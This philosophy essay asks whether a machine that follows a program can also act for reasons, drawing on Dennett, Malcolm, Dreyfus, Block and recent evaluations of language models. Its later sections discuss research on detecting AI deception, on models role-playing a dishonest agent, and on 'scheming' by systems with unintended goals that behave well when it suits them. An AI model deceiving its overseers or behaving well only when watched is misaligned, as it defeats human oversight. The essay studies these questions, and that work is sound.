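Davidson's cases leave out the program, but one of Dennett's centres on it. In an essay from the 1970s, Dennett reported a programmer's criticism that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. Anyone who had played the program would understand the remark, but the program contains nothing equivalent to "Get the queen out early".

Suppose the program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position partly by the number of squares its pieces could move to. The queen can't move at all at the start of a game, but in the open it can reach more squares than any other piece, so moves that free it tend to get high scores. Bringing the queen out early is then a result of the programmer's rule for counting squares and the way chess pieces move.

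Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what such a machine will do. From the physical stance, we use the present state of the circuits and the laws of physics to work out what the circuits will do. From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as it should and follow the program, in this case by calculating the scores. From the intentional stance, we treat the machine as an agent with beliefs and desires, and ask what would be reasonable for it to do. A human opponent has no time to calculate millions of scores, so she assumes that the program wants to win and to get its queen out, and she sets a trap for the queen.

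Besides saving time, the intentional stance can show what different programs have in common. Another programmer might write completely different code that also brings the queen out early, and the same trap would work against both programs, but the similarity would be hard to see in either listing. Dennett (1992) makes a similar point in a fable, *Two Black Boxes*. One box sends strings of bits to another, and a red or green light comes on depending on which button someone presses on the first box. The string is different every time. When investigators open the second box, they find an ordinary computer, and they can trace the few billion operations that each string sets off. They find nothing unusual, but they still can't say what all the strings that turn on the red light have in common. The strings turn out to encode sentences, and one button sends true sentences while the other sends false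 ones.

So the investigators could predict every flash and still miss the pattern. This supports the view that a program description can be complete in its own terms while another description of the same machine is also true and informative. It is the best evidence so far that one system can have both kinds of description. It is still an open question whether the second description really ascribes intention.

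If a system has intentions whenever we can predict its behavior from the intentional stance, then very simple systems have them. For example, we can predict what a thermostat will do by saying it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold. Dennett accepts this, and regards the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. Many philosophers think this shows what is wrong with his view. Okrent can't adopt it in any case, because he uses goals to explain interpreters.

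We can make the test stricter while keeping the idea behind it. A stone rolling downhill doesn't want to reach the bottom, and one sign of this is that it does nothing to get round a wall. If the chess program moves a pawn to open a line for its queen, and finds another line when its opponent blocks the first, "it wants its queen out" explains these moves in a way that "its queen tends to come out" doesn't. The program may also be making a mistake. Beginners learn not to bring the queen out early, because the opponent can develop her own pieces while chasing it. Given its own aim of winning, then, the program often shouldn't bring its queen out early. When it does, it makes the same sort of mistake as a lion that crouches where the buffalo can see her.

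The practice description also requires that a player make legal moves because they are the moves one ought to make. The program makes only legal moves, but so far we have no grounds to say that it makes them for that reason. If the chess authorities changed the rules for castling tonight, the program would castle in the old way tomorrow, while Kasparov would read the announcement and adapt. A more capable program might also read the announcement and castle correctly the next day. It would then behave much more like someone who castles as one should because one should, and it would still be following its program at every step.

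## Whether following a program rules out acting for reasons

Suppose a chess program is given an announcement that the rule for castling has changed, and it then castles in the new way. We can explain the move by saying that this is how one ought to castle now. But an engineer can explain the same move from the program, the text of the announcement and the state of the machine, without mentioning what anyone ought to do. If her explanation is complete, the rule seems to add nothing to it. In that case no agent could satisfy both of Okrent's descriptions, because an agent that ran a program would never do anything *because* it should.

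### The man on the ladder

The best-known argument of this kind is about brains, not computers. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a complete science of the nervous system that could explain every movement of a human body not caused by outside forces. Its laws would all have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in state q, it makes movement m", and none would mention a purpose.

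Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it back. We ordinarily explain this by saying that he wanted his hat and believed he had to climb the ladder to reach it. Malcolm thought such explanations rely on the principle that if someone wants a thing and believes an action is necessary for getting it, he will do it unless something interferes. He held that this principle is true because of what the words mean. If the man had a ladder, wasn't afraid of heights and faced no other obstacle, but stayed on the ground, then he didn't really want his hat back. A law about nerves, by contrast, could turn out to be false however many obstacles we excluded. So no discovery about nerves could refute the principle about wanting, but one might show that the principle doesn't apply to anyone.

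Malcolm argued that a complete science would show exactly that:

1. The state of the man's nervous system is sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have made the same movements even if he hadn't wanted his hat.
3. A desire causes a movement only if the movement wouldn't have happened without it.
4. So his desire didn't cause his movements, and the same goes for every other desire.
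5. A creature whose desires never affected what it did would have no desires.
6. So if the science is true, nobody has desires or intentions.

Malcolm called the man's neural states his "programming", and the argument looks just as good if its first step describes a real program instead.

He added that nobody could consistently assert this science was true, since asserting is an intentional act. He accepted that this wouldn't make the science false. The paradox also depends on the six steps, so it gives us no further reason to believe them.

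### Would he have climbed anyway?

In a 1969 reply, the philosopher Alvin Goldman accepted the third step, except when an event has two causes that are each sufficient to produce it. But he denied that a desire must be unnecessary if a neural state is sufficient.

According to the first step, the man would have climbed without wanting his hat *if his nervous system had been in the same state*. The second step also requires that it would have been in the same state, and perhaps it wouldn't. The movements of a car engine's parts are enough to turn the wheels. It doesn't follow that the wheels would have turned even if the engine hadn't been running, because the parts can't move like that unless it is running. If wanting the hat depends on the man's neural states in a similar way, a complete neural explanation doesn't make the desire irrelevant.

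Malcolm had considered three ways of connecting them. The first was that the desire *is* the neural state. He thought this made no sense, because we would have to discover whether the desire was somewhere in the man's brain. But we can say that an engine's running turns the wheels without finding a separate place for the running. The second was that the neural state causes both the climbing and the intention to climb. Malcolm objected that the state which makes people climb might then always cause an intention *not* to climb, and everyone might always do the opposite of what they intended. This is a good objection to treating intentions as side effects. But if nothing could be an intention to climb unless it normally led to climbing, that is also a reason to count intentions among the causes of what we do. The third was that having the intention consists in the man's behaviour, including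 his preparations, what he says and the climbing. Malcolm objected that a man can intend to climb and then stop because he is afraid of looking ridiculous, and that we can't list all such obstacles without mentioning other desires and beliefs. That counts against defining intentions by behaviour, but Goldman's reply doesn't need such a definition.

In his 1973 reply to Malcolm, Dennett argued that explaining an action by its purpose leaves open what mechanism produced it, which is different from assuming there was none. A chess player can set a trap because she expects a program to bring its queen out, while still knowing that it is a program. This shows that we can explain an action by both purpose and mechanism without contradicting ourselves, though it doesn't show that both explanations are literally true.

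Malcolm doubted this part of his argument. In a postscript, he admitted that he hadn't really proved the two explanations incompatible. But he still felt that sounds seem less like speech once we think of neurons causing them, especially if we imagine a technician controlling the process. The technician may explain the feeling. In one of Malcolm's examples, a boy runs after a ball, and we can't tell whether he wants it or a technician is moving his legs by altering his nervous system. If the technician is in control, the boy would have run that way whatever he wanted. But a nervous system or a program can obey laws without anyone controlling it.

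In 1989 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that an event can't have two complete and independent explanations, except in cases such as two bullets hitting a man at once. So if the neural state and the desire both explain the climbing, we need to know how they are related. They may be the same thing, one may depend on the other, one may cause the other, or each may be only part of the explanation. Kim thought this was a serious problem for Davidson, who held that decisions are physical events but that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. On that view, it can seem that only a decision's physical features cause the action. Saying that the mental depends on the physical doesn't answer Kim unless we can also say how.

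### What the rule explains

Kim's question is easier to answer for the chess program. The engineer's explanation starts from the announcement and doesn't explain why it was made. The chess authorities adopted a new rule and published it, so the program received different text and made a different move. The adoption of the rule is an earlier cause in the same causal chain, so it doesn't compete with the later causes.

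Malcolm's second step also fails here. If the authorities had left the rule alone, the same program would have castled in the old way. The driverless car that was in its garage when the government reversed the traffic lights would have stopped at red whatever the law was. Both machines run programs, but only the chess program changes its behaviour when the norm changes. So we can't tell whether a machine's behaviour depends on a norm just from knowing that it runs a program.

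An agent's behavior can depend on a norm without the agent acting because it should. If a mechanic hears about the new traffic law and rewires an engine to cut out at green, the law explains why the engine behaves differently, but only the mechanic responded to it. The chess program is a better candidate, since it reads the announcement itself. But if it would obey any text at the same web address, including a prankster's notice that bishops may now jump over pawns, it is responding to the text, not to the rule. A person would wonder about the notice, ask other players and perhaps look for a second source. A program that did all this, and corrected itself when opponents objected, would be a much better candidate. Neither Malcolm's nor Kim's argument shows that no program could do this.

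A follower of Heidegger might say instead that "because it should" doesn't name a cause. Malcolm accepted something like this for cases like sudden braking. A driver may have no intention to brake before she does it. He thought that her intention in braking makes the movement count as an action but doesn't cause it, so it doesn't compete with a neural cause. But he didn't think this could save intentions in general. Most of what we do has parts, as when someone dips a brush in order to paint a wall, and he argued that such activities couldn't exist if "in order to" never explained anything. So this proposal doesn't avoid his argument, and we still need Goldman's reply.

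The problem also arises for people. A driver's respect for the law moves her foot only through her eyes, memory and nerves. If a complete account of what happens inside an agent ruled out acting "because one should", a complete neuroscience would rule it out for the driver too. Anyone who uses the argument only against computers has to explain why a complete neuroscience would be different.

### Consciousness

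Another objection is that anything running a program lacks something that acting for reasons requires, most obviously consciousness. This shows that programmed machines can't act for reasons only if intentions require consciousness and nothing that runs a program is conscious. Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't establish the second claim. It shows at most that following the rule book isn't enough for consciousness, so something that runs a program might still be conscious.

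Okrent rejected the first claim on Heidegger's behalf. Philosophers had already been asking what Heidegger's work means for machines, for example in *Heidegger and artificial intelligence* (Preston 1993). Barua later accepted Okrent's reading and contrasts Heidegger with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl observed in 1891 that we can grasp only very small numbers directly and have to use signs for the rest. He wrote that when we calculate with signs, our minds work much like machines, using "blind mechanical" devices. The results are true, but Husserl wanted a justification that the person calculating could see for herself. Barua concludes, against Dreyfus, that machine intelligence fits more easily into Heidegger's philosophy than into Husserl's.

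This is an effective reply to someone who relies on Heidegger to show that machines can't think. But a philosopher who shares Husserl's view can say that Heidegger left out the most important condition, and neither Okrent nor Barua shows that he was right to leave it out.

### The first person

Baker argued that computers can't act because they lack a particular kind of self-awareness. Berkich explains that Baker took her account of intention from the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, for whom intending to do something is thinking "I shall do it" and endorsing the thought. No description can replace the word "I" in this thought. In the Greek story, Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of Laius, without realising that he is the killer. He could learn any number of facts about "the killer" and still not conclude "It was me". Baker argued that a machine receives only third-person facts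 like these and so could never get from them to a thought about "I". She inferred that machines can't lie, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes, because trying to avoid mistakes means intending to conform to a norm. If she was right, nothing that runs a program could satisfy the practice description.

Berkich gives two replies. The first is that Davidson's account of intention doesn't require the thought "I shall do it". A robot would need a belief that *it* will bring something about by acting, and such a belief can be about the robot without involving the concept "I". The second is that Baker understood programming too narrowly. She treated a program like the notched disc in a wind-up toy car, which fixes the car's route before it moves. But machines can collect information with sensors, learn by trial and error, and write new programs. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity made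 their own maps and chose their own routes around obstacles. Berkich describes this as forming intentions "of the crudest sort".

The reply about programming is the weaker of the two. Baker objected to the kind of information a machine has, regardless of whether a programmer or a camera supplied it, and what a rover's camera records is still third-person information.

A better answer is that a program contains instructions as well as information. Suppose Robot 7, a hospital robot, receives the message "Robot 7 is blocking the fire door". More facts about Robot 7 won't help if the robot doesn't connect them with its own wheels. But a programmer can write an instruction that moves the wheels whenever such a message arrives. The message then affects the robot much as the thought "I'm in the way" affects a person. Baker may be right that no amount of third-person information compels anyone to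 think "I", but it doesn't follow that a machine can't use information as being about itself.

Baker later distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that wants its bone will dig where it remembers burying it, without needing a concept of itself. Only people have the robust perspective, which lets them think of their thoughts as their own. Berkich suggests that machines might at least have the rudimentary kind. He also points out that children move easily from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one, and that Baker didn't explain how.

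So the practice description may require different things for different practices. A driver can stop at a red light if she can tell where the light is in relation to her, but to apologise for driving through one, she probably has to think of the mistake as hers. That second requirement would make some practices much harder for a machine to join, but it doesn't show that following a program excludes a machine from all of them.

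### Knowing what matters

Dreyfus's main argument was more practical. He claimed to have found that programs succeeded at tasks where only a few facts could matter, such as draughts, and failed at tasks where any fact might matter. In a 1974 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he complained that Bernard Williams had looked for a proof that intelligent machines were impossible, although Dreyfus had explicitly denied offering one. Williams apologised for not having made that denial clear.

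One of his examples was the sentence "The book is in the pen." To work out that the pen is probably a playpen, we have to know roughly how big books and pens are. But in a James Bond film, the book might well be in a fountain pen. So the situation determines which facts are relevant and what we can conclude from them.

Dreyfus had developed the point in 1972 with the example of betting on a horse race. The horse's age, past results and jockey usually matter. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey's mother may have died yesterday. A programmer could store in the machine the fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody would think to label it "useful for betting on horses", because it is useful for countless other things. If the machine checks every stored fact for its effect on the race, it will never finish. If it leaves some out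 to save time, it will sometimes miss the one that matters. A rule for choosing which facts to check has the same problem, since the machine would need to identify the situations the rule was for.

In his reply, Williams asked how Dreyfus's argument applies to simpler creatures. Dreyfus had emphasised the unity of the human cultural world, but animals outside that world also have to pick out what matters. A hunting lion notices the direction of the wind and ignores most of what it can see. If Dreyfus's argument depends on culture, it doesn't show that a machine couldn't be as intelligent as a lion.

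Dreyfus returned to the problem in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). By then researchers had tried several ways round it. Marvin Minsky had proposed "frames", which list what normally matters in a typical situation, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus objected that a program would need another frame to identify the situation as a birthday party, and so on. Rodney Brooks built robots that used continual sensor readings instead of a stored model of the world. Dreyfus thought this an important advance, but the robots responded only to a fixed set of features. Philip Agre's program Pengi, which played a video game about penguins and blocks of ice, likewise worked because Agre had decided beforehand what could be relevant.

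Dreyfus was more hopeful about the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. Freeman proposed that when a rabbit sniffs, its whole olfactory bulb settles into one of several patterns of activity, like a ball rolling into one of several hollows. The rabbit's experience has shaped the hollows, so the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as that there is food. The rabbit doesn't have to identify a carrot and then look up whether carrots matter. Learning something new also slightly changes all the other patterns. Dreyfus argued that if our brains work like this, we can respond to what is relevant without searching through a list of facts.

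Freeman had programmed his model on a digital computer. Dreyfus thought it remained to be seen whether such a model could produce intelligent behaviour, and that even if it could, it would be "a very long way" from human intelligence. For things to matter to the machine as they matter to us, its program would have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of anyone building such a model.

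This objection is about what engineers can achieve, not whether one agent could satisfy both descriptions. The regress of rules arises only if a machine has to use rules about what matters to work out what matters. Neither Freeman's program nor a language model needs a list of facts labelled "relevant to horse racing". The rules in Freeman's program were about patterns of activity in a rabbit's brain. A language model's rules are about multiplying and adding numbers, and training it on one text changes weights that it also uses for others.

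### What Deep Blue remembered

Dreyfus's pessimism about chess had a similar gap. He never claimed that computers would always play badly, although people often said he did. He accepted that a computer could play chess in principle, but he classed chess as an "uncomputable" game in practice. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, reconstruct his reasons as a process of elimination.

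A computer playing chess could try every possible continuation, but there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Nobody knows of a shortcut for chess like the one for nim. In nim, players take turns removing as many matches as they like from any one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows contain 3, 4 and 5 matches. In binary, these numbers are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two matches from the first row changes it to 001, so that every column has an even number of ones. A player who leaves every column even after each turn is certain to win, without having to look ahead.

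The remaining option was to look ahead only along promising lines, using rules of thumb that experts supply. Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts know when to break such rules and can't put that knowledge into further rules.

Deep Blue looked ahead along selected lines, but it also stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position had come up before, the program could consider how often players had chosen each move, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. If a move's record was good enough, the program could play it without looking ahead. Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus overlooked this possibility. A grandmaster may be unable to say why a move looked right, but the record of the move preserves some of her skill, and a program can use that record by following completely explicit rules.

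They see a resemblance between Deep Blue and ChatGPT, which also draws on records of what people have done. The comparison is limited because Deep Blue could use its stored games in this way only when they matched the position on the board, while a language model can respond to a sentence that nobody has written before. But both programs benefit from people's knowledge of what matters, without anyone having to state that knowledge as rules.

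### Competence and intention

Recent results make the practical objection look much weaker than it did in 1972 or 2007. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an agent completes about half the time. Over several years, its estimates for the best agents have grown from seconds to hours. An agent could hardly complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours without often distinguishing what matters from what doesn't.

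Most of these tasks are in software and have a clear standard of success, so agents that do well on them may not do well in a situation as open as Dreyfus's horse race. A defender of Dreyfus can also object that these agents depend on text by people who have bodies and needs. That may be true, but depending on such text doesn't show that the agents lack competence.

Even perfect scores wouldn't show that an agent has intentions. Berkich notes that philosophers who doubt that machines have minds have long insisted that sophisticated behaviour alone isn't enough for a mind like ours. In the case of the practice description, this is because a test records whether an agent produced the right result, and agents can produce the same result for different reasons or for none. Suppose two agents repairing the same software both follow the company's rule that every change needs a written explanation.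 One would stop writing explanations if the company dropped the rule, and would ask what to do if two rules conflicted. The other writes them only because nearly all the examples in its training had them, and would continue even if the company dropped the rule. Both get the same score, but only the first shows any sign of following the rule because it should.

A low score wouldn't show that an agent lacks intentions either. Lions often fail to catch the prey they are hunting. A child who has just learnt chess may lose every game she plays, but she still moves her bishops diagonally because that is how one moves a bishop.

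## Testing the claim by building a machine

If neither high nor low scores settle whether a machine has intentions, it is unclear what Okrent expected us to see when he suggested building one. Building a machine answers half of the question, because its engineers know which program it runs and nobody has to test whether it satisfies the program description. But their plans don't show whether it also does what it should, because it should. To find that out, we first have to decide what would count as seeing that a machine satisfies the practice description.

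### Passing for a person

Turing's conversation test is the oldest candidate. Turing offered it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He didn't claim that passing it is logically sufficient for thought, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. But a long conversation gives an interrogator many chances to look for purposes. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe the other person may know it. So the interrogator can try to find out whether the machine also has reasons for its replies.

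Davidson objected in 1990 that typed replies can't show this. An interrogator who reads "There's a dog in the garden" knows what those words mean in English. To find out what the machine means by them, if it means anything, she would have to see how its use of "dog" is connected with dogs, and she can't see that during the test. Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that makes a similar point. A clever octopus listens to messages between two stranded people until it can predict them, and then impersonates one of them. It does well at small talk, but it fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words with circumstances it has never observed.

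Perhaps a machine's words can get their meaning from somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even new text from a language model might inherit meaning from the human text the model learnt from, though they think cases where a model seems to refer to something new are a problem for this idea. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false even if no chain of human communication links the names in them to what they name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have.

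Whoever is right, the conversation test has a problem. If the machine's words get their meaning from people, a meaningful reply is evidence of those people's intentions. If the machine needs intentions of its own for its words to have meaning, the interrogator can't assume that its replies are answers until she knows it has such intentions. She could try to work out its meanings and intentions together, as we do with people, but she would need to watch what it does as well as read what it types.

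### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a conversation test of any fixed length. For an hour-long test, programmers first write and store every hour-long conversation in which one side talks sensibly. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block held that the only intelligence the machine exhibits is its programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

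This machine would even cope with a change in the rules of chess. The programmers have foreseen every announcement the interrogator could make, including a rule change, and have stored suitable replies. The machine would seem to adapt without ever working out what the new rule requires.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block showed that sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee thinking, but his example is a much weaker objection to treating such behaviour as evidence of thinking. A real machine has limited storage, so if it can respond sensibly to an enormous range of remarks, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, and we can investigate what that is.

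### Membership and decision

In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that an intelligent machine would have to take a person's place in a social group, much as an artificial heart takes an organ's place in a body. Whether a machine has done this is hard to judge, because people constantly make up for its shortcomings. If a calculator shows 6.9999999 where the answer should be 7, we read it as 7 and hardly notice that we have corrected it. It therefore helps to look at who corrects whose mistakes. If people correct the machine but it never corrects them, it is more like a tool of the group than a member.

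Being treated as a member isn't enough either. Some British regiments give a goat a rank and can demote it for misbehaving on parade. The soldiers' practice is real, but when the goat behaves well, its reason isn't that a soldier should behave that way.

In 1964, Putnam imagined a robot whose psychology matched a person's and asked whether it would be conscious. He found no argument that settled the question, and concluded that we have to decide the answer rather than discover it. He preferred to count such robots as conscious, because he thought that excluding them for what they were made of would be as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

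Part of the practice description does seem to depend on a decision. Whether a hospital robot is a porter, and so does wrong if it breaks the porters' rules, depends partly on whether the hospital treats it as one. No experiment could show that it had been a porter all along. But the hospital can't decide that the robot does things *because* porters should do them, any more than the regiment can decide this about the goat. That depends on what the robot would do if the norms were different, which we can try to find out.

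### What a success would prove

If we agree on criteria and one machine meets them, that machine is enough to show that one agent can both act purposefully in a social practice and follow formal rules. Even a thousand failures wouldn't show that this is impossible, because those machines may have had too little memory or poor training, and the next one might succeed. People failed to build a flying machine for centuries before one flew.

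For any particular machine, though, the success that would prove compatibility is harder to establish than failure. If a robot keeps breaking the ward's norms after many corrections, although it could easily keep them, then it doesn't in general do what it should, and it fails the practice description. But a robot that keeps the norms may be doing so for some other reason. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which an agent that follows a norm would behave differently from one that acts for another reason.

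### Trying and failing

The practice description begins with acting for ends. A test of this has to distinguish an agent that doesn't try from one that tries but isn't capable enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) designed such a test for language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measured it in a text world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful model would measure every block several times.

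The researchers first asked each model simply to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. This gave the height that the model would reach if it made full use of its ability to measure. Its score was

goal-directedness = (actual height − random height) / (full-ability height − random height)

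where the random height is what one gets on average by stacking any two blocks. If that is 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most of them didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take more. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers taller, but still shorter than its abilities allowed. The models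 ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score may reflect a fairly stable trait.

Newer models may well do better. A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may also have learnt to keep its answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. A high score doesn't show that the goal is the model's own either, since a ten-line program that measures every block fifty times and stacks the two tallest would score about 1.

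What would make a goal the machine's own? Okrent's later work ties goals to staying alive, which seems to exclude computers. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks instead at how a system learnt. The program AlexNet learnt to label photographs through a training procedure that supplied the correct label after each photograph and adjusted the network. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which photograph came next. Butlin holds that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goal.

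He contrasts it with a system that learnt to play Atari games from the screen and the score. Nobody told it the correct moves, and each move affected what it saw next. It kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the points it could expect in the long run from making move a in situation s. After each move, it shifted that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the points it has just won, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later points count for less. Suppose a move wins nothing but leads to a situation from which the system expects 10 points, and its old estimate for the move was 2. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate goes up. In this way the system learns to make moves that are useful only because of what they lead to. Butlin argues that learning of this kind can give a system goals.

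By this standard, the ten-line program has no goals, but a language model that was trained with rewards for finishing long tasks may have some. Even so, a goal of this kind allows only the sort of mistake a lion can make. A game-playing system that misses an easy chance to score has pursued its goal badly, but it hasn't broken a social norm.

### Four questions about a robot porter

For social norms, we can ask four questions about what a machine does:

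1. Does it correct its own mistakes?
2. Does it accept correction from others?
3. Does it carry a norm into new cases?
4. Does it change when the norm changes, although its reward doesn't?

By its reward I mean the score that its training teaches it to increase.

Suppose a hospital robot brings patients their meals, and its reward depends only on how many arrive hot. Porters on this ward have always knocked and waited for an answer. One morning the staff agree that knocking wakes patients who have just had surgery, and that everyone should instead press a button that turns on a small light by the bed. Using the light takes longer than knocking, so the robot will probably deliver fewer hot meals if it does this. The robot hears the staff agree, but nobody changes its program or reward.

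| Question | What we would hope to see | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Does it correct its own mistakes? | It starts to knock, stops, and presses the button before anyone complains. | It only reacts to complaints. |
| Does it accept correction? | After one nurse corrects it, it uses the button at every door, even when she has gone home. | It only avoids annoying that nurse. |
| Does it carry the norm into new cases? | It speaks softly to a patient who has a curtain and no button, and goes straight in if someone has fallen. | It has learnt one response to one kind of door. |
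| Does it change with the norm? | It uses the button although this costs it points. | It does whatever raises its score. |

We would still have to check that the robot isn't just copying the other porters or obeying any notice it reads. We could test for the first by bringing in temporary porters who still knock, and for the second by putting a false notice on the wall. Unlike with a human porter, we can also make two copies of the robot, let only one hear the staff's decision, and compare what they do.

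If the robot passed, a sceptic could still say that training has rewarded it for more than hot meals. Its earlier training may have rewarded it for pleasing people, and pressing the button pleases them. This is a difficulty, because a robot's makers may not know everything that its training encouraged. But a human porter's parents also rewarded her for being considerate, and we don't conclude that she follows no norms. We can test the suggestion with a case where following the norm would displease someone. A popular nurse in a hurry might ask the robot to skip the light. If the robot reminds her why the ward introduced it, it isn't simply pleasing whoever is there.

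The sceptic might instead say that the robot is imitating the considerate porters in the many descriptions it has learnt from. Freire and colleagues discuss a similar worry about moral judgement, the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. We can reply by testing the robot on cases that are less and less like anything in the data. The sceptic can always find some resemblance to an old case, but a robot that found the right resemblance every time would be very hard to distinguish from one that had learnt the norm.

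Or she might agree with Searle that nothing has a mind without consciousness. No result from the ward would refute that view, but she would then be rejecting the criteria rather than denying that the robot met them.

### Playing a part

More awkwardly, the robot may be playing the part of a considerate porter. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, came across this problem when they looked for clear examples of language models deceiving someone. An agent deceives strategically only if it has beliefs and goals. We can often work out what an agent believes, wants or does if we know the other two. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and its only actions in an ordinary conversation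 are the things it says.

Smith and colleagues take one example from an existing test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding an incident at a storage site for classified documents, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, which the test would count as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as if it were writing a story. After prompts from this test, the researchers told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. It nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

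A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. This time the researchers found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of the idea. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They suggest that some prompts give a model a part to play and others change what it believes. Following Dennett, they call a system's state a belief if treating it as one helps to predict what the system does, so someone with a stricter view of belief could dispute that any of these prompts change what a model believes.

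The prompt "You are a porter on this ward" might therefore do either. But playing a part doesn't always involve pretending, since a human porter also takes on a role when she puts on her uniform. An actor playing a porter, by contrast, knocks because the script requires it, and if the actress in the bed really faints, he stops acting and calls for help. We could look for a similar difference in the robot by checking whether it still follows the norm when its prompt doesn't mention porters, when it has no sign that anyone is testing it, and when following the norm puts it at a disadvantage.

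Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this general kind. In one of their examples, a dog whines at the door, gets let out, and plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learnt that whining opens the door. One clue is what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues think models that take actions may offer better evidence than models that only output words, because actions can contradict words. But they warn that behaviour outside an experiment usually has even more possible explanations.

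Researchers don't always rule out such explanations before they attribute goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers in that earlier work too readily saw human traits in other agents, relied too much on anecdote, and lacked a strong theory. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. It adds that good behaviour isn't reliable evidence either, because a capable system with the wrong goals may find it useful to behave well.

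People already attribute motives to AI systems when they judge real events. In August 2026, for example, METR attributed a motive to a group of AI agents in its inquiry into an incident. Freire and colleagues reviewed the arguments about agency and intentionality and found no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality we sometimes attribute to them. They leave open whether artificial minds are possible. Their finding is a reason to be cautious about present claims, but it isn't evidence that the models lack intentionality.

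### Looking inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining their internal representations and their dispositions to act. The experiments with the porter are about its dispositions. Could we also find out what it represents internally?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a long-term project called "thought logging". A thought-logging system would take facts about another system's program and internal states, and perhaps its surroundings, and list what that system currently believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win. Chalmers lets the log use notions of goal and belief broad enough to apply even to a thermostat, so researchers needn't first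 settle whether the machine has a mind.

Researchers have had some success with simple cases. Chalmers describes a network that learnt to play the board game Othello. Its makers trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether, for example, there was a black piece on a certain square. When they changed the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square. This is better evidence that the network uses the activity to represent the board than the probe alone, which shows only that the two are correlated.

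We could try the same thing with the porter. Suppose we found a pattern of activity that went with the ward's use of the light, and replaced it with the pattern that used to go with knocking. If the robot went back to knocking, a representation of the ward's practice would be helping to produce its behaviour, and so guiding it in the causal sense. This would also help to answer Block. Smith and colleagues note that a machine that looks up its answers in an enormous table presumably doesn't store them in a pattern that would reveal which ones are lies. If we could find a pattern in the robot and change it, with sensible effects at many different doors, that would be good evidence that the robot doesn't use such a table.

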